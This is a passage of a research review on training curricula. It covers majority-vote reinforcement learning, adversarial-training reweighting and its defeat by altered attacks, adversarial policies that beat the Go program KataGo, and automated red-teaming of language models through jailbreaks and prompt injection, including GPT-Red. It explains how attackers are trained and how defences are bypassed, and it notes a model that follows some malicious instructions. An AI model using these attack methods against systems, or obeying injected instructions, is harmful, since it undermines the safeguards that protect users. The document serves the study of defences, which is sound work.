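Training on majority votes can match training with a checker, even though a wrong majority would seem only to strengthen itself. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by the way each update adds up the effects of a whole batch of problems on the same parameters. In the models they measured, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch of one run, 76 of 256 problems had a wrong majority. The update from the majority vote still raised the expected success rate on 82% of those 76, because the other problems outweighed the wrong label.

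The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they push the update in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the checker's rewards for the same set of answers and measuring the similarity between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction. With 20% of rewards flipped at random, similarity stayed at 1. It fell to 0.29 when they flipped 20% by a rule that targeted the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, and it was negative at 31%. The errors of the majority vote behaved like random flips.

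This result is reassuring about scattered errors but not about systematic ones. If a model makes the same mistake on every problem of one kind, as the classifier does with white dogs, the wrong labels add up. The extreme case is a model that answers 0 to every question. The measurements also left out every group in which the checker would have given all answers the same reward, because such a group has no correct update to compare with. For the main model, this removed 92 of 256 problems, including all those it failed every time, although a majority vote can still reward wrong answers on them. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble with widely shared misconceptions and with problems repeated many times, which is consistent with the collapse after repeated passes. They recommend new and varied problems.

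### Whether skipped problems improve anyway

The argument against uncertainty-directed curricula assumes that training on other inputs does not repair confident errors. Wilson and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on this, because they tested a model on problems it had not trained on. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. On all 500 test problems, training with a checker reduced the share with a wrong majority answer from 25% to 16%, while majority-vote training reduced it to 23%.

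Errors can therefore disappear without direct training, and in this run correct rewards on the other problems removed nearly two fifths of them. But a wrong answer may hold the majority by only a small margin, and those majorities are presumably the easiest to overturn. The evidence also comes from short runs with one model, from a family that improves even with meaningless rewards.

The results are worse for problems the model never solves. In Cai and colleagues' tests, ordinary reinforcement learning did not raise the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, as it should have if practice on solvable problems regularly brought unsolvable ones within reach. However, they cite other work in which longer and carefully controlled training did bring more problems within reach. The third premise thus seems largely false for problems the model sometimes solves and closer to true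 for problems it never solves. A curriculum can safely skip the sometimes-solved problems for a while, but the never-solved ones probably need outside help, such as a teacher's solution.

Skipping should also be temporary, because difficulty changes during training. Jia, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty drift in *CVPO*. Their method compares success rates between rounds and gives more weight to hard problems once progress has stalled both on problems with success rates below 30% and on those above 80%. A simpler approach is to retest skipped problems at intervals and return any that the model now sometimes solves to training. If a checker grades the answers, retesting also shows how many problems remain unsolved. If a majority vote grades them, problems that the model consistently answers with the same wrong answer would still be counted as solved, because the vote would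 still be unanimous.

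## Adversarial training that favours examples near the decision boundary

The curricula in the earlier sections select from inputs that already exist or that a simulator can generate. Adversarial training creates difficult inputs by altering training examples until the model gets them wrong. The standard version gives every example the same weight. Some later versions favour examples near the decision boundary, where a classifier is usually least sure of its answer. Tests of these versions show which errors can remain as a result.

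### The min-max objective

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ in B_ε(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the network with parameters θ, and L is the loss. B_ε(x) is the set of images that differ from x by at most ε, which usually limits the change in each colour value. The inner maximum represents an attacker who searches this set for the image with the highest loss. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the parameters to minimise the average of these highest losses.

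Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from the original image or a random point close to it.
2. Find out for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it a small step in that direction.
3. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit.
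4. Repeat, typically ten times during training.

With ε = 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10 images, each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. PGD finds an image with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest, so a network can withstand PGD and still fail on another image within the same limit.

### Weights based on distance from the boundary

The clearest test of a boundary-directed curriculum is GAIRAT, the method presented in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers found that networks large enough to fit every ordinary training image still cannot fit all the altered ones within 100 passes through the data. They conclude that a network should use its limited capacity on the images that matter most for the boundary. As training continues, more images withstand the attack, and the few that still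 fail receive too little attention.

GAIRAT measures an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify the image. The weight is

w = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]/2

where K is the maximum number of steps and λ sets how quickly the weight falls. With K = 10 and λ = −1, a setting from the experiments, the formula gives these weights.

| Steps until the network errs (κ) | Weight |
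|---|---|
| 0 (wrong without any change) | 0.9997 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.02 |
| 10 (still right at the end) | 0.000006 |

The method then rescales the example weights in each batch so that they average 1. Suppose that in a batch of 100 images, 20 are misclassified after three attack steps and the other 80 never are. The 80 together then have about 1/36,000 of the weight of the 20. Example weights lose their effect in networks that classify every training example correctly, but adversarially trained networks rarely do, so these weights can have a lasting effect.

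κ depends on the correct label, unlike an uncertainty signal computed on an unlabelled pool. If the network confidently classifies a training image of a white dog as a cat, that image has κ = 0 and gets the highest weight. GAIRAT therefore gives high weight to confident errors on its training images, and little weight to images that the network classifies correctly and PGD fails to change.

On CIFAR-10, the method seemed to improve robustness considerably with little downside. The first two columns of results below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last comes from a later re-examination.

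| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under PGD with 20 steps | Under PGD with scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.6% | 46.7% | 52.6% |
| GAIRAT | 85.5% | 53.8% | 43.9% |

### How a changed test exposed the weakness

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) carried out the re-examination in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They retrained the network and changed one detail of the attack, multiplying the class scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities. They did this only while searching for harmful images, and it would not have changed the network's answers anyway, because the highest score stays the highest. Accuracy fell from 55% to 44% according to their summary, and from 53.8% to 43.9% according to their detailed results.

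The same change made the attack weaker against standard adversarial training. If each method is judged by whichever of the two attacks damages it more, GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead of standard training to about three points behind. The comparison is not exact, because Hitaj and colleagues tested a publicly available network for the standard method. Running PGD for longer would not have revealed GAIRAT's weakness, since 200 steps had hardly lowered its accuracy.

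PGD follows the slope of the loss to find a nearby image that the network misclassifies. It can fail because no such image exists or because the slope doesn't lead to one. Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's apparent robustness to the second problem, known as gradient masking. Multiplying the network's scores by a constant can help an attacker, because PGD weights each wrong class by its probability. If a network with ten classes gives the correct class a score of 1.0, one rival 0.9 and the other eight 0, the rival gets only 24% of that weight, even though it is by far the easiest class to reach. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the rival's share to 99.9%.

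PGD testing missed the weakness in GAIRAT because GAIRAT also used PGD to set the training weights. An image that withstood PGD got almost no weight, so training did little to protect it against other attacks, and the PGD test then counted it as safe. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, found that about four fifths of the training images had weights below 0.2. They also found that the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD differed from the 10,000 most vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which aims for the most probable wrong class.

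The next table shows their results for a smaller network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack combines several different attacks.

| Training method | Ordinary images | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.9% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| GAIRAT | 81.0% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 32.6% |
| Local reweighting | 82.8% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 48.6% |

GAIRAT scores 5 points higher than standard training against the attack used to set its weights, but 16 points lower against AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem in an appendix, where they reported that accuracy fell to around 40% under CW for both methods. They attributed the drop to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing.

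### Later weighting schemes

Gao and colleagues' own method, local reweighting, sets a minimum total weight for each image. If the altered versions of an image have a combined weight below a constant C, the unaltered image gets the difference, so no image drops out of training, much as with a selection floor. Local reweighting removed the harm GAIRAT had done, but also most of the benefit. Compared with standard training, it gained 1.8 points under PGD, 0.8 under CW and nothing under AutoAttack.

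*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the step count, which can take only a few values and depends on where the attack starts. Its weights depend on the margin between the probabilities of the correct class and the most probable wrong class, measured on the altered image. According to Fakorede and colleagues, this scheme also does well against PGD but poorly against stronger attacks, so a finer measure of distance did not solve the problem.

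Fakorede and colleagues use the weight

w = α · e^(−γp) · D + β

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of the unaltered image, D measures how much the attack changes the network's prediction, and α and γ are constants. The constant β keeps every weight above a minimum. They report better results than both earlier schemes across a range of attacks.

They also give a good reason to favour vulnerable images. In earlier work they cite, an ordinary network classified about 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly, while an adversarially trained network under attack classified only about 17% of cats and 59% of ships correctly. Weighting all images equally had left cats with very little protection, which the average accuracy did not show.

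### Go programs that lose while sure of winning

Agents trained by self-play make confident errors for a different reason. They generate their training data by playing against copies of themselves, so a position that neither copy would steer towards rarely occurs in training. An uncertainty-directed curriculum similarly rarely picks inputs the model is sure about, but self-play doesn't rank positions by how unsure the agent is.

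KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search, measured in visits per move, then looks ahead. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), KataGo can start self-play games after several randomly chosen moves or from slightly modified positions of past games, in addition to playing ordinary games.

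Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves and could query KataGo's network while planning. It faced successively stronger versions of KataGo that used more and more search.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A hard-coded rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the version with this rule, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it exploited a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

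This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting well above the level of the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. It loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing good Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

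For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes KataGo as still confident many moves after the loss was inevitable, which fits the definition of a blind spot. A curriculum that started extra games from positions KataGo rated as close to even would have skipped most of these positions. KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately with more search, so a large gap between its estimates with little and with much search might be a better signal for choosing starting positions.

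### What new adversaries did to the repaired programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even when the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different cyclic attack to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

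Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. The first defence alternated training for nine rounds. In each round, an adversary was trained to find a new attack, and KataGo then played 18% of its training games against that adversary. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer.

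| Program under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic positions in training | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Also positions from the two attacks above | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Games against successive adversaries | 512 | 81% |
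| KataGo after nine rounds | Games against successive adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row shows a new kind of attack. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevented it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table were variants of the cyclic attack.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, adds that the win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% at 4,096 visits, but training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train its opponent.

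Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues rule out convolutional networks as the cause and consider self-play a likely one. A program that only faces opponents that play the way it does may never have to learn how to judge a ring of stones. The researchers haven't shown this directly, and they leave open the possibility that the problem lies in deep learning more generally. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently didn't reach one.

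Later work on network design has reduced the weakness further. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with the usual ones and cut an adversary program's success from 70% to 24%. New adversaries often beat Tseng and colleagues' defences, so a stronger test would be an adversary trained against the new network. KataGo's public training run added a large network in April 2026 that is newer than any in the table, so these win rates may not apply to it.

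Self-play agents have related weaknesses in other games. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker blocks some of an agent's available actions in small poker games and other environments. Blocking deliberately chosen actions did 2.2 times as much damage as blocking random ones in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. No Go opponent has this power to block actions, so the result is better evidence of agents' dependence on a few key decisions than of weaknesses in rarely visited positions.

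Training an adversary for every test takes a lot of computation. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that requires no training and searches for varied situations in which a given agent fails.

### Whether repairs near the boundary spread

Supporters of boundary-directed training can reply that errors near the boundary are the ones that matter. An attacker limited to small changes can succeed only on inputs close to the boundary. Fixing an error there should also help with similar inputs, because they lie along the same stretch of boundary. Zhang and colleagues compare the images their method favours to the support vectors of a support vector machine.

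The geometric part of this argument holds despite GAIRAT's failure, because an image that is far from the boundary in every direction is safe from small changes. But κ measures distance only along the path that PGD takes, and many images that looked far away were close in another direction. A team that relies on such a measure should keep a minimum weight on every example and test the trained model with attacks that were not used to set the weights.

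The geometric argument also depends on the limit on the attacker. A Go opponent can make any legal move and, over many moves, steer the game into positions that KataGo is nearly certain about but misjudges. Protecting the positions KataGo is unsure about would not prevent this.

The Go experiments had mixed results on whether repairs spread. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, though its training data still included games against them. It remained vulnerable to rings with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside. People hardly notice these differences and find each variant about equally easy to defend against. Training on many examples of the error had not taught the network the general rule that amateurs learn easily. This is strong evidence for the premise that training on other inputs can leave confident errors in place, since even closely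 related inputs were not enough.

A win rate against a newly trained adversary shows only that some weakness remains, not how many positions the repair fixed. A program could handle 99% of cyclic positions correctly after the repair and still lose most games to an opponent that had found the rest. Such a repair might be good enough for a program that meets ordinary opponents.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 91.2% to 16.2%. Successful attacks on the original weak spot fell by 96%, but a retrained attacker found another that had not mattered before.

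Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. A team planning this kind of training should therefore expect to use most of its computing to find attacks.

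## Red-teaming frontier models and training on what it finds

Red-teaming is a search, by people or models, for inputs that make a system misbehave. The adversaries that beat the Go program KataGo did this. Developers of language models now train attackers in a similar way and use the resulting attacks as training examples. Because red-teaming looks for failures, rather than for uncertainty as an uncertainty-directed curriculum does, it can also find errors the model makes with confidence.

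In the invented pool of 10,000 inputs, red-teaming would give each of the 200 confident errors the same weight as each of the 400 unsure ones. It needs a judge to recognise failures, which may be a person, a program or a second model. It is also biased, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to return to whatever has worked, so it may keep finding the same cluster of errors and never try the others.

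Most of this work concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a harmful answer that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone tries to make the model follow instructions that it should ignore. A direct injection comes from the user and conflicts with the developer's instructions, while an indirect one comes from third-party material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page or email. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker succeeds. It does not measure coverage, which is how many distinct kinds of attack the search has tried.

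### What a partial test can show

Let K be the set of all kinds of attack that a real opponent might use, and let a_k be the success rate of kind k against a particular model. The model's worst-case robustness is

R(K) = 1 − max_{k in K} a_k

A test that covers only a subset T of these kinds measures R(T). The largest value in a subset cannot exceed the largest value in the whole set, so R(T) ≥ R(K), which means the test can overstate worst-case robustness but cannot understate it.

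| Kind of attack (invented) | In the test? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2% |
| B | Yes | 5% |
| C | No | 40% |

Here the measured worst-case robustness is 95%, but the true figure is 60%. Averages can err in either direction. The average over A and B is 3.5%, and adding a third kind that never succeeds would lower it to 2.3%. The inequality also assumes that the test measures each success rate correctly under realistic conditions. A measured rate can be too high because the sample is small, the judge counts a harmless answer as a failure, or the test omits safeguards used in deployment.

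A partial test can overstate a defence's robustness. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven published defences on simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. They used static attacks, written in advance, and then adaptive attacks, in which a program uses the outcome of each attempt to revise the next. For each defence, they took the success rate of the most successful attack of each type. The average rate across defences rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Some defences that had looked among the best against static attacks failed in up to half of the adaptive cases.

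Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases. The static tests used 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40, drawn from cases where the model was vulnerable. Comparing static and adaptive attacks on the same 40 cases would show more clearly what adaptation adds.

### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* observes that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce varied new attacks that don't work. Training makes attackers much more effective but can make the repetition worse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same problem. Their 14-billion-parameter attacker got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on 79% of a benchmark's goals with a single message.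 A version of the same base model that others had modified only to remove its refusals succeeded on 23%, so attacking is a skill a model has to learn. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together, the attacker came to use only a narrow set of approaches.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep a model's word choice more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept word choice random but left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can evidently phrase the same idea in many ways, so the researchers think a remedy has to work on strategies rather than words.

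Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing in November 2026. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals, and an embedding model turned each attack into a vector, so that similar texts lay close together. For goal b after u updates, let d_b(u) be the average distance between the attacks for that goal. The share of the original spread that remains is

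ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

A value of 1 means no narrowing, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread has been lost. Tava ran the training three times, with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates in each run.

| Run | Spread retained | Spread retained, comparing attacks of similar length | First attacks that succeeded, before training | First attacks that succeeded, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
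| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

The second column of results matters because attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to lie closer together even with an untrained attacker. Length accounts for only some of the decline. Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven broad families. One family made up none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. At the end of training, that family made up 79% of successes in run 1 but only 32% in run 3.

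A team that watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. By the last update, at least one of the eight attacks succeeded for every goal in every run. The spread rose at first in two of the three runs, so checking it early would also have been reassuring. Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results, so the reported uncertainty is somewhat too small, but the spread fell by similar amounts in all three runs.

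In a second study from the same month, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Version of the training | Spread retained after 12 updates | Spread retained after 24 updates | Share of attacks that succeeded after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender both learn | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
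| Defender stays fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Both learn, attacker at half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

In this experiment, a defender that learned delayed the attacker's narrowing but did not prevent it. Some of the gap at 12 updates is chance, because each version had only one run and the first two versions already differed after two updates, before the defender had changed in either. The defender's updates were also small, and larger ones might have had more effect.

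Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward, which depended only on success. During the first 12 updates, attacks that resembled an earlier success for the same goal succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the others, whether or not the defender was learning. An attacker rewarded only for success will therefore drift towards attacks like those that worked before. Late in the first version of the training, more than four fifths of attacks used the same opening. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest.

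Suppose 14 attacks in a GRPO group of 16 follow the dominant pattern and two do not, with the success rates just given. The average reward is about 0.61 and its standard deviation about 0.49. The expected advantage is roughly (0.62 − 0.61)/0.49 = +0.03 for the dominant pattern and (0.52 − 0.61)/0.49 = −0.18 for the alternatives. The values in Tava's records are similar, near zero for the dominant pattern and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the rest over several updates. A kind of attack that works half the time exposes a serious weakness in the defender, but training makes the attacker use it less and less because another kind works slightly better.

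The attacker also learns nothing from goals on which all 16 attempts fail, since these form zero-variance groups. In Tava's first study, only 39% of groups provided a training signal at the start. The attacker is trained to find the defender's failures, but it learns only from goals whose outcome is still uncertain, much like the curricula for mathematics problems.

Checking for repeated wording would not have caught this. In all three versions, the overlap of three-word sequences between attacks stayed within a few percent of its starting level, while the spread in meaning fell by 30% to 48%. A team that wants to track coverage needs a measure based on meaning or strategy, ideally with some attacks labelled by people, which Tava's studies did not include.

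### GPT-Red and its many defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attempt to keep such a search varied at the scale of a frontier model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5 as an attacker, using about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker and its defenders learn together through self-play.

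1. The program draws a task, such as research on the web or work on a code repository, and one of several defender models.
2. It sets a goal for the attacker, such as getting private data out, and decides which part of the material the attacker may change.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits one attack.
4. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to any attack that breaks the rules.
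5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.
7. Both models learn from the result.

The attacker often has access to the probabilities the defender assigned to its own words, so it can use the defender's uncertainty to guide its attacks. The attacker's reward still depends only on whether the attack worked.

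In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of strategies. Adding many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness.

| Kind of attack (invented success rates) | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 70% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 60% |

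An attacker that trains only against defender 1 will learn to use attack A every time. If it meets all three defenders equally often, using only A succeeds 33% of the time, while matching the attack to the defender succeeds 73% of the time. Rewarding success then favours keeping all three kinds of attack, but only as long as no single kind beats every defender.

Wallace and colleagues tested an early version by training an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then trying the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many did not carry over, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. The researchers also read through GPT-Red's attacks and found strong variety, even for a single task. They give no figure comparable to Tava's, so the evidence that many defenders keep attacks varied is weaker than the evidence that attacks narrow without them. When they trained only the attacker,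 it did worse against unfamiliar defenders and was more likely to repeat itself, which agrees with Tava's result for the fixed defender.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) compares the attacker GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, which differed from GPT-Red's training tasks. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and people found one in 13%. Some of that advantage comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5 without special training roughly matched the human attackers when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and it did much better once it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it never considers.

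### How far the training of GPT-5.6 carried over

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues first measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender over several trials. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and used the stronger half for testing. They also excluded from this training one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, where a model works on software with many tools.

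| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and the held-out area | The model resists more than 50% of attacks, and up to 89% on the best of these tests |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeed |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | None succeeds, after correction of one grading error |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeed |

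The first row is good evidence that repairs can spread. Practice on weak attacks improved resistance to strong ones and to attacks in areas where the model had not practised. This goes against the third premise of the argument about uncertainty-directed curricula, that training on other inputs leaves the remaining errors in place. But the repairs were incomplete, because the model still failed on at least 11% of the attacks in each of these tests and on nearly half in the hardest. (Wallace and colleagues say that ambiguous cases and grading mistakes can keep any model from a perfect score, so the true failure rates are probably somewhat lower.)

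The last row, from OpenAI's announcement, is the most impressive number but has the narrowest scope. It is an average over all GPT-Red's attempts, and an opponent with 1,000 independent tries at 0.05% each would have a 39% chance of at least one success. The average also weights each kind of attack by how often GPT-Red uses it. If 50 of 100,000 attempts succeeded, and all 50 were of one kind that GPT-Red tried only 60 times, the average would still be 0.05%, but that kind of attack would have succeeded 83% of the time. The published figure does not rule this out, and a narrow attacker would make it more likely.

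One earlier discovery shows how large such a cluster can be. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injections that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, a model that had already had substantial training against injections. Wallace and colleagues report that resistance to a collection of these attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. Before the discovery, a test without that class could have made GPT-5.1 look robust. (Neither source gives the model's confidence during these failures, so they may or may not have been blind spots in the strict sense.)

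OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. This matters because a model that does less is harder to attack. However, GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and Wallace and colleagues plan to train it further on all three.

The repaired versions of KataGo lost to newly trained adversaries, so a harder test for GPT-5.6 would be to train a new attacker against the finished model. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5. The new attacker would show whether the repair removed the weaknesses or only those GPT-Red could find. Wallace and colleagues intend something similar, since they expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker.

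### When narrow attacks lead to narrow repairs

A small pilot experiment by He and colleagues shows what can go wrong if the attacks lack variety. They took a training set of static prompt injections and added attacks that a reinforcement-learning attacker had generated against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Most of the generated attacks followed just two templates. They then trained the model on the combined set and tested it on kinds of attack missing from the set.

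| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out static attacks that succeeded, on average | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Attacks from one unseen family that succeeded | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Attacks by an adaptive search that succeeded | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 44.5% | 40.8% |
| User's tasks completed without an attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The training cut the average success rate of unfamiliar static attacks by about two fifths, but one family of attacks succeeded slightly more often. An average can hide such an increase. If the held-out attacks had come from three families of equal size, for example, the success rates of the other two would have fallen by 23 points each. He and colleagues conclude that the model had learned brittle filters for the patterns in its training set. Their figures support the milder conclusion that the training helped against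 many unfamiliar attacks but not all. Even the adaptive search, which they present as bypassing the defence, succeeded less often than before.

The last row shows that the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 12 points after training. Attack success rates don't measure this drop, and a defender can look safer on them simply because it finishes fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

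Training also repaired Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender unevenly. The defender learned alongside the attacker that settled on a few approaches. They tested the defender on four collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Collection | Attacks that succeeded on the original model | After training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker | After training with a 14-billion-parameter attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
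| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |

With the larger attacker, the attacks' success rate fell by at least three quarters on the first three collections but by only about two fifths on DAN, whose jailbreaks differ most from the training attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may explain this. A competing method reduced the success rate on DAN to 10.3% with the same base model, so the model was able to learn more. But the two methods differ in several ways, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of attack variety in this setting.

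The stronger attacker produced the better defender on every collection, even though its attacks had also narrowed. The attacker's strength matters especially at the start. When both models began without prior practice, the defender soon dominated because rejecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, and the attacker then had few successes to learn from.

Frontier developers also see uneven results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists text pasted by users among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5 and needs its own prompting patterns. Pasted text reaches the model in the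 user's message, whereas an indirect injection usually arrives in a tool's output. Good results on tool outputs may not carry over to pasted text, so a team should test the two separately.

### Rewarding new kinds of attack

If rewarding only success narrows the search, the obvious remedy is to reward variety too. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier study from OpenAI, rewarded its attacker for differing from its past attempts, and applied this to both jailbreaks and indirect injections. It is hard to define which differences matter. Comparing the words of two attacks counts every rewording as new. Comparing their sentence vectors is less sensitive to rewording, but attacks with similar vectors can work in different ways, and attacks with distant vectors can rely on the same trick.

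He and colleagues' method, RETA, compares strategies instead.

1. A language model writes a short description of the strategy behind each successful attack, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector.
2. An algorithm looks for a small set of basic strategies from which it can rebuild all the descriptions, using only a few for each.
3. For each new attack, the program finds the basic strategies that come closest to its description. A judge model scores from 1 to 5 how well they explain it.
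4. A poorly explained attack earns a higher diversity reward. If it also succeeds, its description enters the archive, and the program recomputes the basic strategies every 50 training steps.

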